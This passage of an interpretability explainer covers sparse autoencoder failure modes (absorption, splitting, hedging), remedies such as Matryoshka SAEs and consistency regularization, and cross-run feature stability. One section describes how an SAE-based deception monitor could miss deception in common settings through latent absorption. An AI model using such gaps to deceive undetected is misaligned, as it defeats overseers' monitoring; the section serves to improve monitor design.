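To measure the absorption rate, the researchers looked at words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's split latents. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction was somewhat similar to the probe's. The rate is the number of these cases divided by the total number of words that the probe classified correctly.

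Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, hundreds in all, including some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The measured rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb a feature together or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also covers only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has already moved information about the letter to the position where it answers.

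A larger dictionary has more narrow latents, but its broad ones can be less reliable. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for a different letter. This worked better with the 16,000-latent SAEs than with the 65,000-latent ones. Even with the smaller SAEs, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

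### A monitor for deception

Suppose a network has one direction for deception and another for exams, and cheating in exams is common in the training text. An SAE could lower its sparsity penalty by learning a "deception in exams" latent that fires in place of the two simpler ones. A monitor that tracks only the "deception" latent would then miss cheating in exams.

The example is hypothetical, but the arithmetic suggests that such gaps are most likely where the combination is frequent, because a composed latent then reduces the sparsity penalty more. The monitor would therefore tend to miss deception in its most common settings. An inspector who looked only at the texts that activate the "deception" latent most strongly would not notice the problem, because all of them would be real cases of deception. The inspector would also need to check texts where the latent should have fired but did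 not.

One fix is to add to the monitor every latent that has absorbed part of the deception direction. These latents may be hard to find, since the cosine similarity in the "short" case was only 0.12. A monitor could instead ignore the latents and take the dot product of the activation vector with the deception direction. If the directions for deception and exams are perpendicular, this gives the same reading for cheating in exams as for any other deception of equal strength. But the dot product can raise false alarms that a latent's encoder direction helps prevent.

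### One binary property, ten or more latents

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found a kind of splitting that, unlike composition and absorption, produces latents without recognisable meanings. They studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model represents whether this name came first or second.

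That property has two values, and two vectors are enough to describe it. Makelov and colleagues calculated each value's vector by averaging the activations over sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. They could then switch the property by subtracting one vector and adding the other. They tested edits like this on the two names as well. In all their tests, the model's prediction after an edit agreed more than 80% of the time with its prediction when the original activations were replaced with those from a sentence that really had the new value.

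The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on the same task often used ten or more latents for this one binary property. The clearest case was in one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences that shared a value of the property, and the groups mostly did not overlap or have a clear meaning. SAEs trained from other random starting points or on other data learned latents that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting, but they allow that the SAE may not have failed, because the best sparse description of the activations may not include the binary property.

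They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 100 dimensions. Each point belongs to one of two clouds, with centres 4 units apart, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it in every dimension. SAEs with only two latents learned to point one at each centre for a range of sparsity penalties. But when the researchers built an SAE with 1,000 latents by drawing directions at random from the clouds, it had a lower total loss than the best two-latent solution, whatever the weight on the sparsity penalty. More training data would not change this, because the random directions do not depend on the training sample.

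The noise is a likely explanation. A point's squared length averages 104, with 100 from the noise and 4 from the distance to the centre. Two latents along the line between the centres can rebuild only what lies on that line, which leaves an error of at least 99. Extra latents can reduce that error by rebuilding some of the noise. If this explanation is right, the pressure to split comes from the reconstruction term, and a researcher could not remove it by adjusting the sparsity penalty.

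The same attention head also showed that an SAE can lack latents for real features. The head holds both the name that is the right answer and the repeated name, and erasing either changes the model's output by about the same amount. The data contained 216 names, and across many settings, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, the SAEs often had a good latent for every answer name but never for more than 22 of the repeated names. The vectors for the answer names were only slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank those vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared.

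They call this feature occlusion. Their measure counted only latents with an F1 score above 0.5, and in an artificial version of the problem, the gap between strong and weak features faded under looser criteria. The dictionary may therefore still contain the repeated names, but in latents that match them less cleanly. Even so, counting only the latents above the threshold would wrongly suggest that the network represents far fewer of these names than of the answer names.

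### Too few latents, or too few active ones

Small dictionaries avoid some of these problems, but their latents can mix features. Suppose half of the pictures contain only "blue", the other half contain "blue" and "square", and the SAE has a single latent. If its decoder direction is exactly "blue", the squared error is 0 for the first kind of picture and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Tilting the direction 32 degrees towards "square" lowers the average to 0.19, but the SAE then reconstructs a picture containing only "blue" as if "square" were also present at a strength of about 0.45.

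This is feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes features that tend to occur together. The sparsity penalty does not cause it, because the tilt raises the average L1 from 1 to 1.11. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging because each feature can have its own latent, but it also allows absorption and composed latents. There may be no width that eliminates both problems.

A badly chosen L0 can also cause mixing. If an SAE can use only one latent per input, the simple dictionary reconstructs half of a blue square and leaves an error of 1, while the composed dictionary leaves no error. This is consistent with the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low mixes correlated features.

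If the limit is too high, it no longer rules out mixtures. Suppose "blue" and "square" never occur together, but the SAE may use two latents at once. It could learn one latent for their sum and two for their difference, one in each direction. Two of these three latents together can rebuild either feature exactly, so the reconstruction error is no higher than that of a dictionary with one latent for each feature.

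The right L0 for an input would be the number of features active on it. That number varies from one input to another, and researchers do not know it before they have identified the features.

### Matryoshka SAEs and consistency regularization

Several designs change the training objective to discourage these effects. A Matryoshka SAE (2025) divides its latents into nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the activation vector using only its own latents. The smallest group must capture as much of the vector as possible with few latents, which favours general features.

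The "short" example shows how this works against absorption. Suppose the general latent is in the inner group and the specific one is not. With separate latents, the inner group reconstructs the "starts with S" part of "short" and misses the rest, so its error is 1. After absorption, no latent in the inner group fires on "short", and its error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and saves 0.59 in L1, so it now lowers the loss only if the sparsity weight is above about 1.7. The drawback is that the inner group is itself a small SAE, so its loss also rewards hedging.

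Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that the usual penalties fail because they consider one input at a time. On any single input, it is cheaper to let the specific latent do all the work. The inconsistency appears only across inputs, where the same feature sometimes activates one latent and sometimes another. They therefore add a penalty over a whole batch:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i^2 \big(\lVert z_i \rVert + \lVert z_{j(i)} \rVert\big).$$

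Here *n* is the number of latents, *z*ᵢ is the list of latent *i*'s activations across the batch, and *j*(*i*) is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent *i*'s. The weight ρᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries.

Take a batch of five words that start with S, one of which is "short".

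| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total L1 | 6 | 5.41 |
| Length of the general latent's list | 2.24 | 2 |
| Length of the specific latent's list | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of the lengths | 3.24 | 3.41 |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Absorption lowers L1 but raises the sum of the lengths. The weight adds to this difference, because the penalty is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. In effect, the method combines a preference for consistent firing with Till's idea of penalising similar directions.

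The theoretical guarantee covers the sum of the lengths and applies only when absorption has passed a threshold. This threshold is low if the general feature has much more activity of its own than the specific one. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 cases of absorption in their trained SAEs and found that 88.1% met the condition. Most of the rest involved only slight absorption.

The main comparison used SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the least splitting, but were the only design to lose reconstruction quality. Consistency regularization came second on both measures and reconstructed the activations about as well as the standard SAE. It also did better than OrtSAE, which penalises only the similarity of decoder directions. On two larger models with 8 billion parameters, consistency regularization had the lowest absorption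 of the designs tested.

Jin and colleagues gave the new penalty a weight of 5, the highest value they tried that did not harm reconstruction. At 10, reconstruction had begun to worsen. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse. Another approach is to use a meta-SAE after training to try to break composed latents apart.

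### Do the remedies find the network's features?

Two networks could produce exactly the same activation vectors for our coloured shapes at one layer but use them differently. Later layers might read colour and shape separately in one network, and respond only to particular combinations, such as blue squares, in the other. An SAE trained only on that layer's activations will learn the same dictionary for both networks, whatever penalty it uses. If the networks have different features, the dictionary must be wrong for at least one of them.

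A new penalty therefore replaces one bias with another. Matryoshka SAEs are biased towards broad latents, and consistency regularization is biased towards latents with dissimilar directions. If Bricken and colleagues are right that networks pack related features close together, penalising similarity could merge or distort features that the network keeps separate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress real distinctions between features with moderately similar directions.

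Independent evidence about what the network uses can still justify a preference. We have such evidence for first letters, since Chanin's team showed that removing the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 eliminated the latent's effect on the answer. A dictionary that puts that direction back into a single latent is closer to the network's computation, at least for this property. We have no comparable evidence for "the" in mathematical prose, so less splitting there could be either an improvement or a loss of real detail.

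Jin and colleagues also tested whether better-organised latents give more control over the model's behaviour. Their method did better than the standard designs, and about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, on tests of removing a misleading correlation and making targeted changes to what a probe detects. It did no better than the standard SAE on a third test, which measures whether latents can change one attribute, such as a city's continent, without affecting others.

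## Do separately trained autoencoders find the same features?

If a layer has a definite set of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on that layer should learn the same latents, apart from their order. To test this, researchers need a rule for deciding when latents in different dictionaries are the same. The two simplest rules compare either the latents' directions or the inputs on which they fire.

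### Direction and firing

For latents *i* and *j* with unit decoder directions *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ, the similarity of direction is the cosine

$$s_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j .$$

To compare firing, researchers run both latents on the same large sample of tokens and compute the correlation of their activations,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(x_t)-\bar f_i\big)\big(f_j(x_t)-\bar f_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(x_t)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_j(x_t)-\bar f_j\big)^2}} .$$

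Here *x*ₜ is the activation vector at token *t*, and a bar marks a latent's average activation. The correlation is 1 if two latents always rise and fall together, and about 0 if their activations are unrelated.

Decoder cosine and activation similarity often agree. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. They prefer to compare decoder directions because this takes less compute and reflects what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

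Comparing decoder directions and comparing firing can also give different results. The base64 latents for letters and digits have similar decoder directions but respond to different characters, so they are close to one feature by direction and closer to two by firing. Conversely, two properties that always occur together in the text have a correlation of 1, even if the network represents them with perpendicular directions. An SAE would probably give such a pair a single latent, since that lowers the sparsity penalty, and neither measure would then show that there were two properties.

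### Why a threshold gives no clean count

Both measures are matters of degree, but counting features requires deciding whether two are the same, so researchers set a threshold. Identity is transitive, but matching by threshold is not always so. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees have a cosine of 0.94 between neighbours and 0.77 between the outer two. With a threshold of 0.9, the first direction matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third.

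One fix is to merge all directions connected by a chain of matches. That gives one feature here, but it would also do so if the chain continued to 60 and 80 degrees, where the outer directions have a cosine of only 0.17. Another fix is to go through the directions in order and discard any that match one already kept. This leaves one feature if we start with the middle direction and two if we start with the first. Changing the threshold doesn't help either, because there are three features at 0.95 and one at 0.7, and the directions give us no reason to prefer either number.

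Most of the studies below use a cosine threshold of 0.7, or about 46 degrees, which is loose enough for a composed latent to match both of its parts. For example, the decoder direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each of "blue" and "square". Comparing when latents fire gives a similar result. If all nine kinds of coloured shape are equally common, the "blue square" latent has a correlation of 0.5 with each of "blue" and "square", so a correlation threshold of 0.5 would match it with both, even though "blue" and "square" are uncorrelated.

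### Following latents through training

Matching latents by decoder direction can mislead, because Yang (2026) found in *Feature Lottery?* that directions can match closely even when the latents fire on quite different tokens. Yang trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and saved copies during training. Pairing the latents of the untrained and finished SAEs by direction gave a cosine of 0.895, which suggested that little had changed. Pairing them by firing gave a similarity of only 0.13, which rose to 1 by the end of training.

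Yang offers two explanations. One is that the decoder directions move little during training. The other is that a dictionary with many more latents than dimensions contains so many directions that even random ones have close matches. The second explanation seems doubtful at this size, because in 768 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 2,048 others would typically have a cosine of about 0.12. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. They rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

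The first explanation is enough to account for Yang's result, because two copies from one run share a starting point. Separate SAEs can also share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that other researchers' success in matching latents across Gemma's layers depended on this shared seed.

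Matching by firing has its own bias. Yang also paired latents by firing, then compared how strongly the two members of each pair favoured one part of speech, which is itself calculated from firing. Near the start of training, when the latents had no settled identity, the correlation was still about 0.30.

A feature's firing pattern and decoder direction can also settle at different times while the language model is training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched latents by firing, with a threshold of 0.5, and followed about 50 in each model that persisted through most of training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the firing patterns of these latents were already close to their final form, but their decoder directions were still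 almost unrelated to the final ones and took much of the remaining training to settle.

The change in direction affected the model's predictions. When Stecher and colleagues put the early decoder directions into the final SAEs for Pythia-160M, the prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 from ablating the latents. These latents therefore count as the same features from step 1,000 onwards if features are identified by when they fire, but not if they are identified by direction. The similarity in firing is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose latents whose firing stayed similar. The network was also changing, so it may have kept the same property but moved it to a different direction. Comparing directions therefore makes most sense when both SAEs are trained on the same finished network.

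### The same network with a different random seed

When latents come from two different networks, it is more natural to compare when they fire than to compare their directions, since a direction in one network has no fixed counterpart in the other. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random seeds and an SAE on each, then looked for each latent's closest counterpart in the other model. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. Latents were more reproducible than neurons, although part of the gap may arise because there were more latents to choose from. Half of the latents had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.72.

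Paulo and Belrose ran an easier test by keeping the network the same. They trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

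Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose trained more SAEs with different random seeds, and the curve that best fit the decline levelled off above zero.

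The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which makes the threshold less arbitrary than it is for three evenly spaced directions. But some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it identified the texts that activate the latent. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Someone who trained only the second SAE could therefore have missed the court citation feature.

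The result also depends on how researchers define agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures for the same pair of SAEs: the average of each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity to a latent in the other SAE, the fraction of latents for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and essentially Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition of "shared".

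| Latent | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average decoder cosine is 0.68, 75% of the latents have a decoder match and 50% are shared. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a summary as "the agreement between the two SAEs".

### Agreement across many runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They needed many runs because a single comparison cannot show whether a latent is usually found or was found twice by luck. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest activations on each input and so fix L0 at *k*. With *k* at 64, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. About 52% of latents were stable, with a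 match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three values of *k* on Pythia-70m. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs.

| Study | Model | Latents | What a latent needs in order to count | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
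| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 32,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, *k* = 64 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, *k* = 64 | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |

The share falls as dictionaries get larger, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs on the same model agree less. But the table's rows also differ in model and definition, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall comes from size. In all of these studies, every run used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes the latents easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree less.

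Agreement also fell as *k* rose in all three studies. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the stable share was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and only 3% at *k* = 256. Many latents at *k* = 256 were dead or almost dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. One would expect this drop if a loose limit on L0 lets an SAE learn many different mixtures that reconstruct the activations equally well.

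The type of SAE also affects stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an SAE with an ordinary L1 penalty and an average L0 of 62 had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones. It explained 83% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE with *k* at 64. More training reduced the unstable share in the TopK SAEs, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

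### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents tend to matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from an SAE and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

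However, the unstable latents together occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, even though the individual latents differed. This can happen even in a plane, where three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can rebuild any vector using activations of zero or more. Three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same. Every direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so the highest cosine between them is 0.5 and no latent has a match at the usual threshold.

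To test this mechanism, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features general directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although these latents covered a similar part of the space in each run. A researcher comparing these SAEs could detect the plane, but not how many features it held or which ones they were.

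Real unstable latents are much less confined. By one measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively spans, they used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism explains every unstable latent.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions tend to be more stable. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. They had expected the opposite, as the plane example suggests, because many nearby directions in a crowded region could serve equally well.

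Lim and colleagues compared latents' firing across runs to check whether a crowded latent could be matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match in another run and 0.03 or less with the second-best. In the most crowded tenth, the median for the best match was higher, at 0.95.

This is relevant to feature splitting, which produces crowded clusters. If SAEs were cutting a continuous curve or surface into pieces at arbitrary points, the cuts would probably differ between runs, and crowded latents from different runs would fire on somewhat different inputs. The high correlations are evidence against this as a general explanation of crowded latents, though it could still be true for particular properties such as years. They don't help decide whether the crowded latents are real, closely related features or combinations of simpler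 ones.

Combinations could recur just as reliably, because every run uses the same training objective. SAEs from different seeds could all learn the same nine composed latents for coloured shapes, even if the network treated colour and shape separately. An L1 penalty can favour composed latents, so the high stability of SAEs trained with one is not clearly a reason to trust their latents more.

Instability also doesn't show that a latent is spurious. If a layer has more features than the SAE has room for, different runs may find different subsets of them, so the court-citation latent could be a real feature that one run happened to include. The main evidence for using recurrence as a test is a control experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, although latents from the random model could still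 get high scores for their automatic explanations, so checking for recurrence can reveal a failure that isn't apparent from plausible explanations.

### SAE stitching

Two SAEs of different sizes can't match one to one, so SAE stitching compares them by moving latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measuring the effect on reconstruction. Leask and colleagues applied it to two SAEs from Gemma Scope and to SAEs from a set of eight on GPT-2 Small, whose dictionaries double in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

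The first step is to sort the latents of the larger SAE. For latent *i*, one finds the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. The latent is novel if

$$\max_j s_{ij} < \theta ,$$

and is otherwise a reconstruction latent, which means that the smaller SAE already covers similar information. Leask and colleagues set θ at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploratory tests. A latent whose closest counterpart has a cosine of 0.5 would therefore be novel in one model but not in the other.

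The next step is to add the novel latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time. Suppose the smaller SAE has latents for "blue" and "square" but none for "triangle". Given a blue triangle, the smaller SAE reconstructs only the blue part, leaving a squared error of 1. Adding a "triangle" latent from the larger SAE removes the error but raises L0, because one more latent is active.

Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in groups rather than added. If the smaller SAE has "blue" and "square" latents and the larger one has a "blue square" latent, adding "blue square" without removing the other two would make the stitched SAE reconstruct a blue square twice, raising the squared error from 0 to 2. To find which latents to swap together, Leask and colleagues draw a graph that links each latent in the smaller SAE to every latent in the larger one whose cosine similarity with it exceeds θ. They then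 swap each connected group as a whole. L0 falls on average, since the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents.

These swaps group latents that are linked by a chain of matches. For example, suppose one SAE has three colour latents and three shape latents, and a larger SAE has a latent for each of the nine combinations. Each combination has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its colour and with its shape, so at θ = 0.7 the graph connects all 15 latents. This works for stitching, which only requires identifying the latents to exchange. But the group is not a single feature, and its members are not all versions of each other.

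Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of latents. Both kinds of step reduced the reconstruction error on average. In the first pair of SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE therefore seems to lack information about the phrase rather than just describe it coarsely.

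Not all reconstruction latents come from simple splitting. Some had high cosines with several latents in the smaller SAE, as a composed latent would.

Latents below the threshold tended to improve reconstruction and those above tended to harm it, but there were exceptions, so the sorting is only approximate. A latent also counts as novel only relative to one smaller dictionary and one measure of error. Makelov and colleagues showed with artificial data that extra latents can lower the error without representing any further feature.

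### Meta-SAEs and the parts of "Einstein"

To see whether the latents of a large SAE have simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on their decoder directions. A meta-SAE treats each decoder direction as if it were an activation vector and rebuilds it from a small dictionary of meta-latents:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_m a_{im}\, u_m .$$

Here *u*ₘ is the direction of meta-latent *m*, *a*ᵢₘ is its activation on latent *i* and *b* is a constant offset. The training data were the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four per direction.

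Many of the results make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. Others make less sense, such as a latent for the Android operating system that breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

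A sensible list of parts is weak evidence by itself, because people are good at finding connections afterwards. Leask and colleagues therefore tested 1,000 latents by giving a language model, GPT-4o-mini, explanations of the meta-latents active on each one and asking it to pick the latent's own explanation from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a general sense of the topic would often be enough to pick correctly. For example, a latent for Einstein is much easier to distinguish from one for commas than from one for Niels Bohr.

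A comparison with standard SAEs gives stronger support. Leask and colleagues trained a standard SAE with 3,072 latents on GPT-2's activations, and the 2,304 meta-latents closely resembled its latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest counterpart from a standard SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. An SAE trained on activations therefore finds much the same directions as the meta-SAE, so these directions are not just a product of running an SAE on decoder directions. The larger SAE's latents look partly like combinations of them.

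### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues use these results to test for canonical units, a set of features that would be unique, complete and indivisible. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that "true features" exist, which suggests that a large enough SAE might find such a set.

Leask and colleagues give fairly strong evidence that the dictionaries they tried are incomplete. Stitching shows that the smaller ones miss information, and reconstruction error fell with each doubling in size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. This doesn't show that every larger dictionary would be incomplete, and Leask and colleagues note that they did not test any as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

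SAEs trained with current methods don't find a unique set of features, since changing the random seed changes many of the latents. The network itself could still have a unique set. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the training loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). A single best dictionary could exist even if each run stopped at a different, slightly worse one. But the objective may instead have several equally good solutions, as in the plane example, and then better training would not make the runs agree.

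The claim that latents are divisible needs the most care, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. If the unexplained part is perpendicular to the reconstruction, that corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.74 between a latent and the sum of its parts, which would barely pass the threshold for a match between two latents. The remaining 45% could contain noise, further parts that a larger meta-SAE would find, or something specific to Einstein that no list of general properties captures.

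Absorption is an example of the last possibility. The latent for "short" contains some of the "starts with S" direction, so a meta-SAE could correctly identify "starts with S" as one of its parts. The rest of the latent would still represent the word "short", which may well be a basic feature of the network. Finding a general part inside a latent shows that the latent is a mixture, but the network may still have a separate feature for the specific thing.

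The parts also depend on how researchers set up the meta-SAE. Because it is itself a sparse autoencoder with a limit on how many meta-latents it can use, its training favors learning combinations, just as the original SAE's does. With a different dictionary size or limit, "Einstein" might have different parts. Meta-latents need not be the last level either, since researchers could train another SAE on their directions.

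The meta-SAE has only 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, so it has to find components that many latents share. It would find some even if every latent were a basic feature, as long as related features had similar directions, which Bricken and colleagues expect. A shared "scientist" component could mean that the network builds "Einstein" out of "scientist" and other parts. But the network could also have separate features for Einstein, Bohr and Curie whose directions overlap because they make many of the same next words more likely. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about how later layers use the decoder directions, because the directions themselves look the same in both.

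Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their results are evidence that training a larger SAE is not enough to find such units, but they don't settle whether the network has a definite set of features that another method could find.

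## Are two directions distinct features if the network uses them differently?

A functional criterion distinguishes features by how later layers use them. Two directions that respond to the same input, such as "Einstein", are two features if changing one has a different downstream effect from changing the other.

### Measuring the effect of a direction

Let *F* be the function that the rest of the network computes, which turns the activation vector *x* at one layer into an output such as the logits. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the effect of a latent on an input as the change in the output when one removes the latent's contribution:

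$$e_i(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - F(x).$$

The formula works for any direction *d*ᵢ if *f*ᵢ(*x*) stands for how strongly that direction is present. If the output is a list of logits, the effect is a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary.

For small changes, the effect is approximately

$$e_i(x) \approx -f_i(x)\, J(x)\, d_i .$$

*J*(*x*) is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each entry of the activation vector. If the output is a single number, the Jacobian is the gradient, and the estimated effect of removing a latent is minus its activation times the dot product of the gradient and its direction. This estimate avoids rerunning the network for every latent, but it becomes less accurate as the removed contribution gets larger.

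Both formulas depend on the activation as well as the direction, so ablating a latent that stays off has no effect, however well its decoder direction matches a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that a decoder direction can match a feature even though the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present. An ablation would reveal this failure even when the cosine similarity is high.

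To compare two latents, one averages over inputs:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[e_i \cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2}} .$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over inputs. The effect similarity *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the two effects are the same on every input, up to a fixed positive scale, and −1 if they are always opposite.

Suvorikova and colleagues show that this measure simplifies if the Jacobian is the same for every input. To a first approximation,

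$$c_{ij} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}} \times \cos(Jd_i,\, Jd_j).$$

The fraction measures how often the latents fire together. The cosine compares the two directions after the rest of the network has transformed them, so it can differ greatly from the cosine of the directions themselves. For example, if the network's only output is the sum of the activation vector's two entries, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have exactly the same effect.

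The formula also gives a similarity of 0 to latents that never fire together, whatever their effects. The latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" fire on different tokens, so their similarity would be about 0 even if both raised the score of the same answer. To see whether their effects match, one would have to compare *Jd*ᵢ with *Jd*ⱼ directly, because effect similarity only measures whether two latents do the same thing on the same inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues define effect similarity but use firing similarity in their experiments, so they don't show how often the two measures differ in real networks.

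### Two directions that always occur together

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on every French token the directions *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1) are present with equal strength. One later unit reads along *u* and raises the score of accented letters. Another reads along *v* and raises the score of French quotation marks. When both directions have strength 2 on a French token, the activation vector is (2, 2).

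An SAE can rebuild this vector with a single latent whose decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71), at an activation of 2.83. With separate latents for *u* and *v*, the L1 norm of the activations would be 4, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the single latent.

| Intervention | Activation vector | Accent unit | Quotation unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove *u* | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
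| Remove *v* | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Remove the SAE's latent | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

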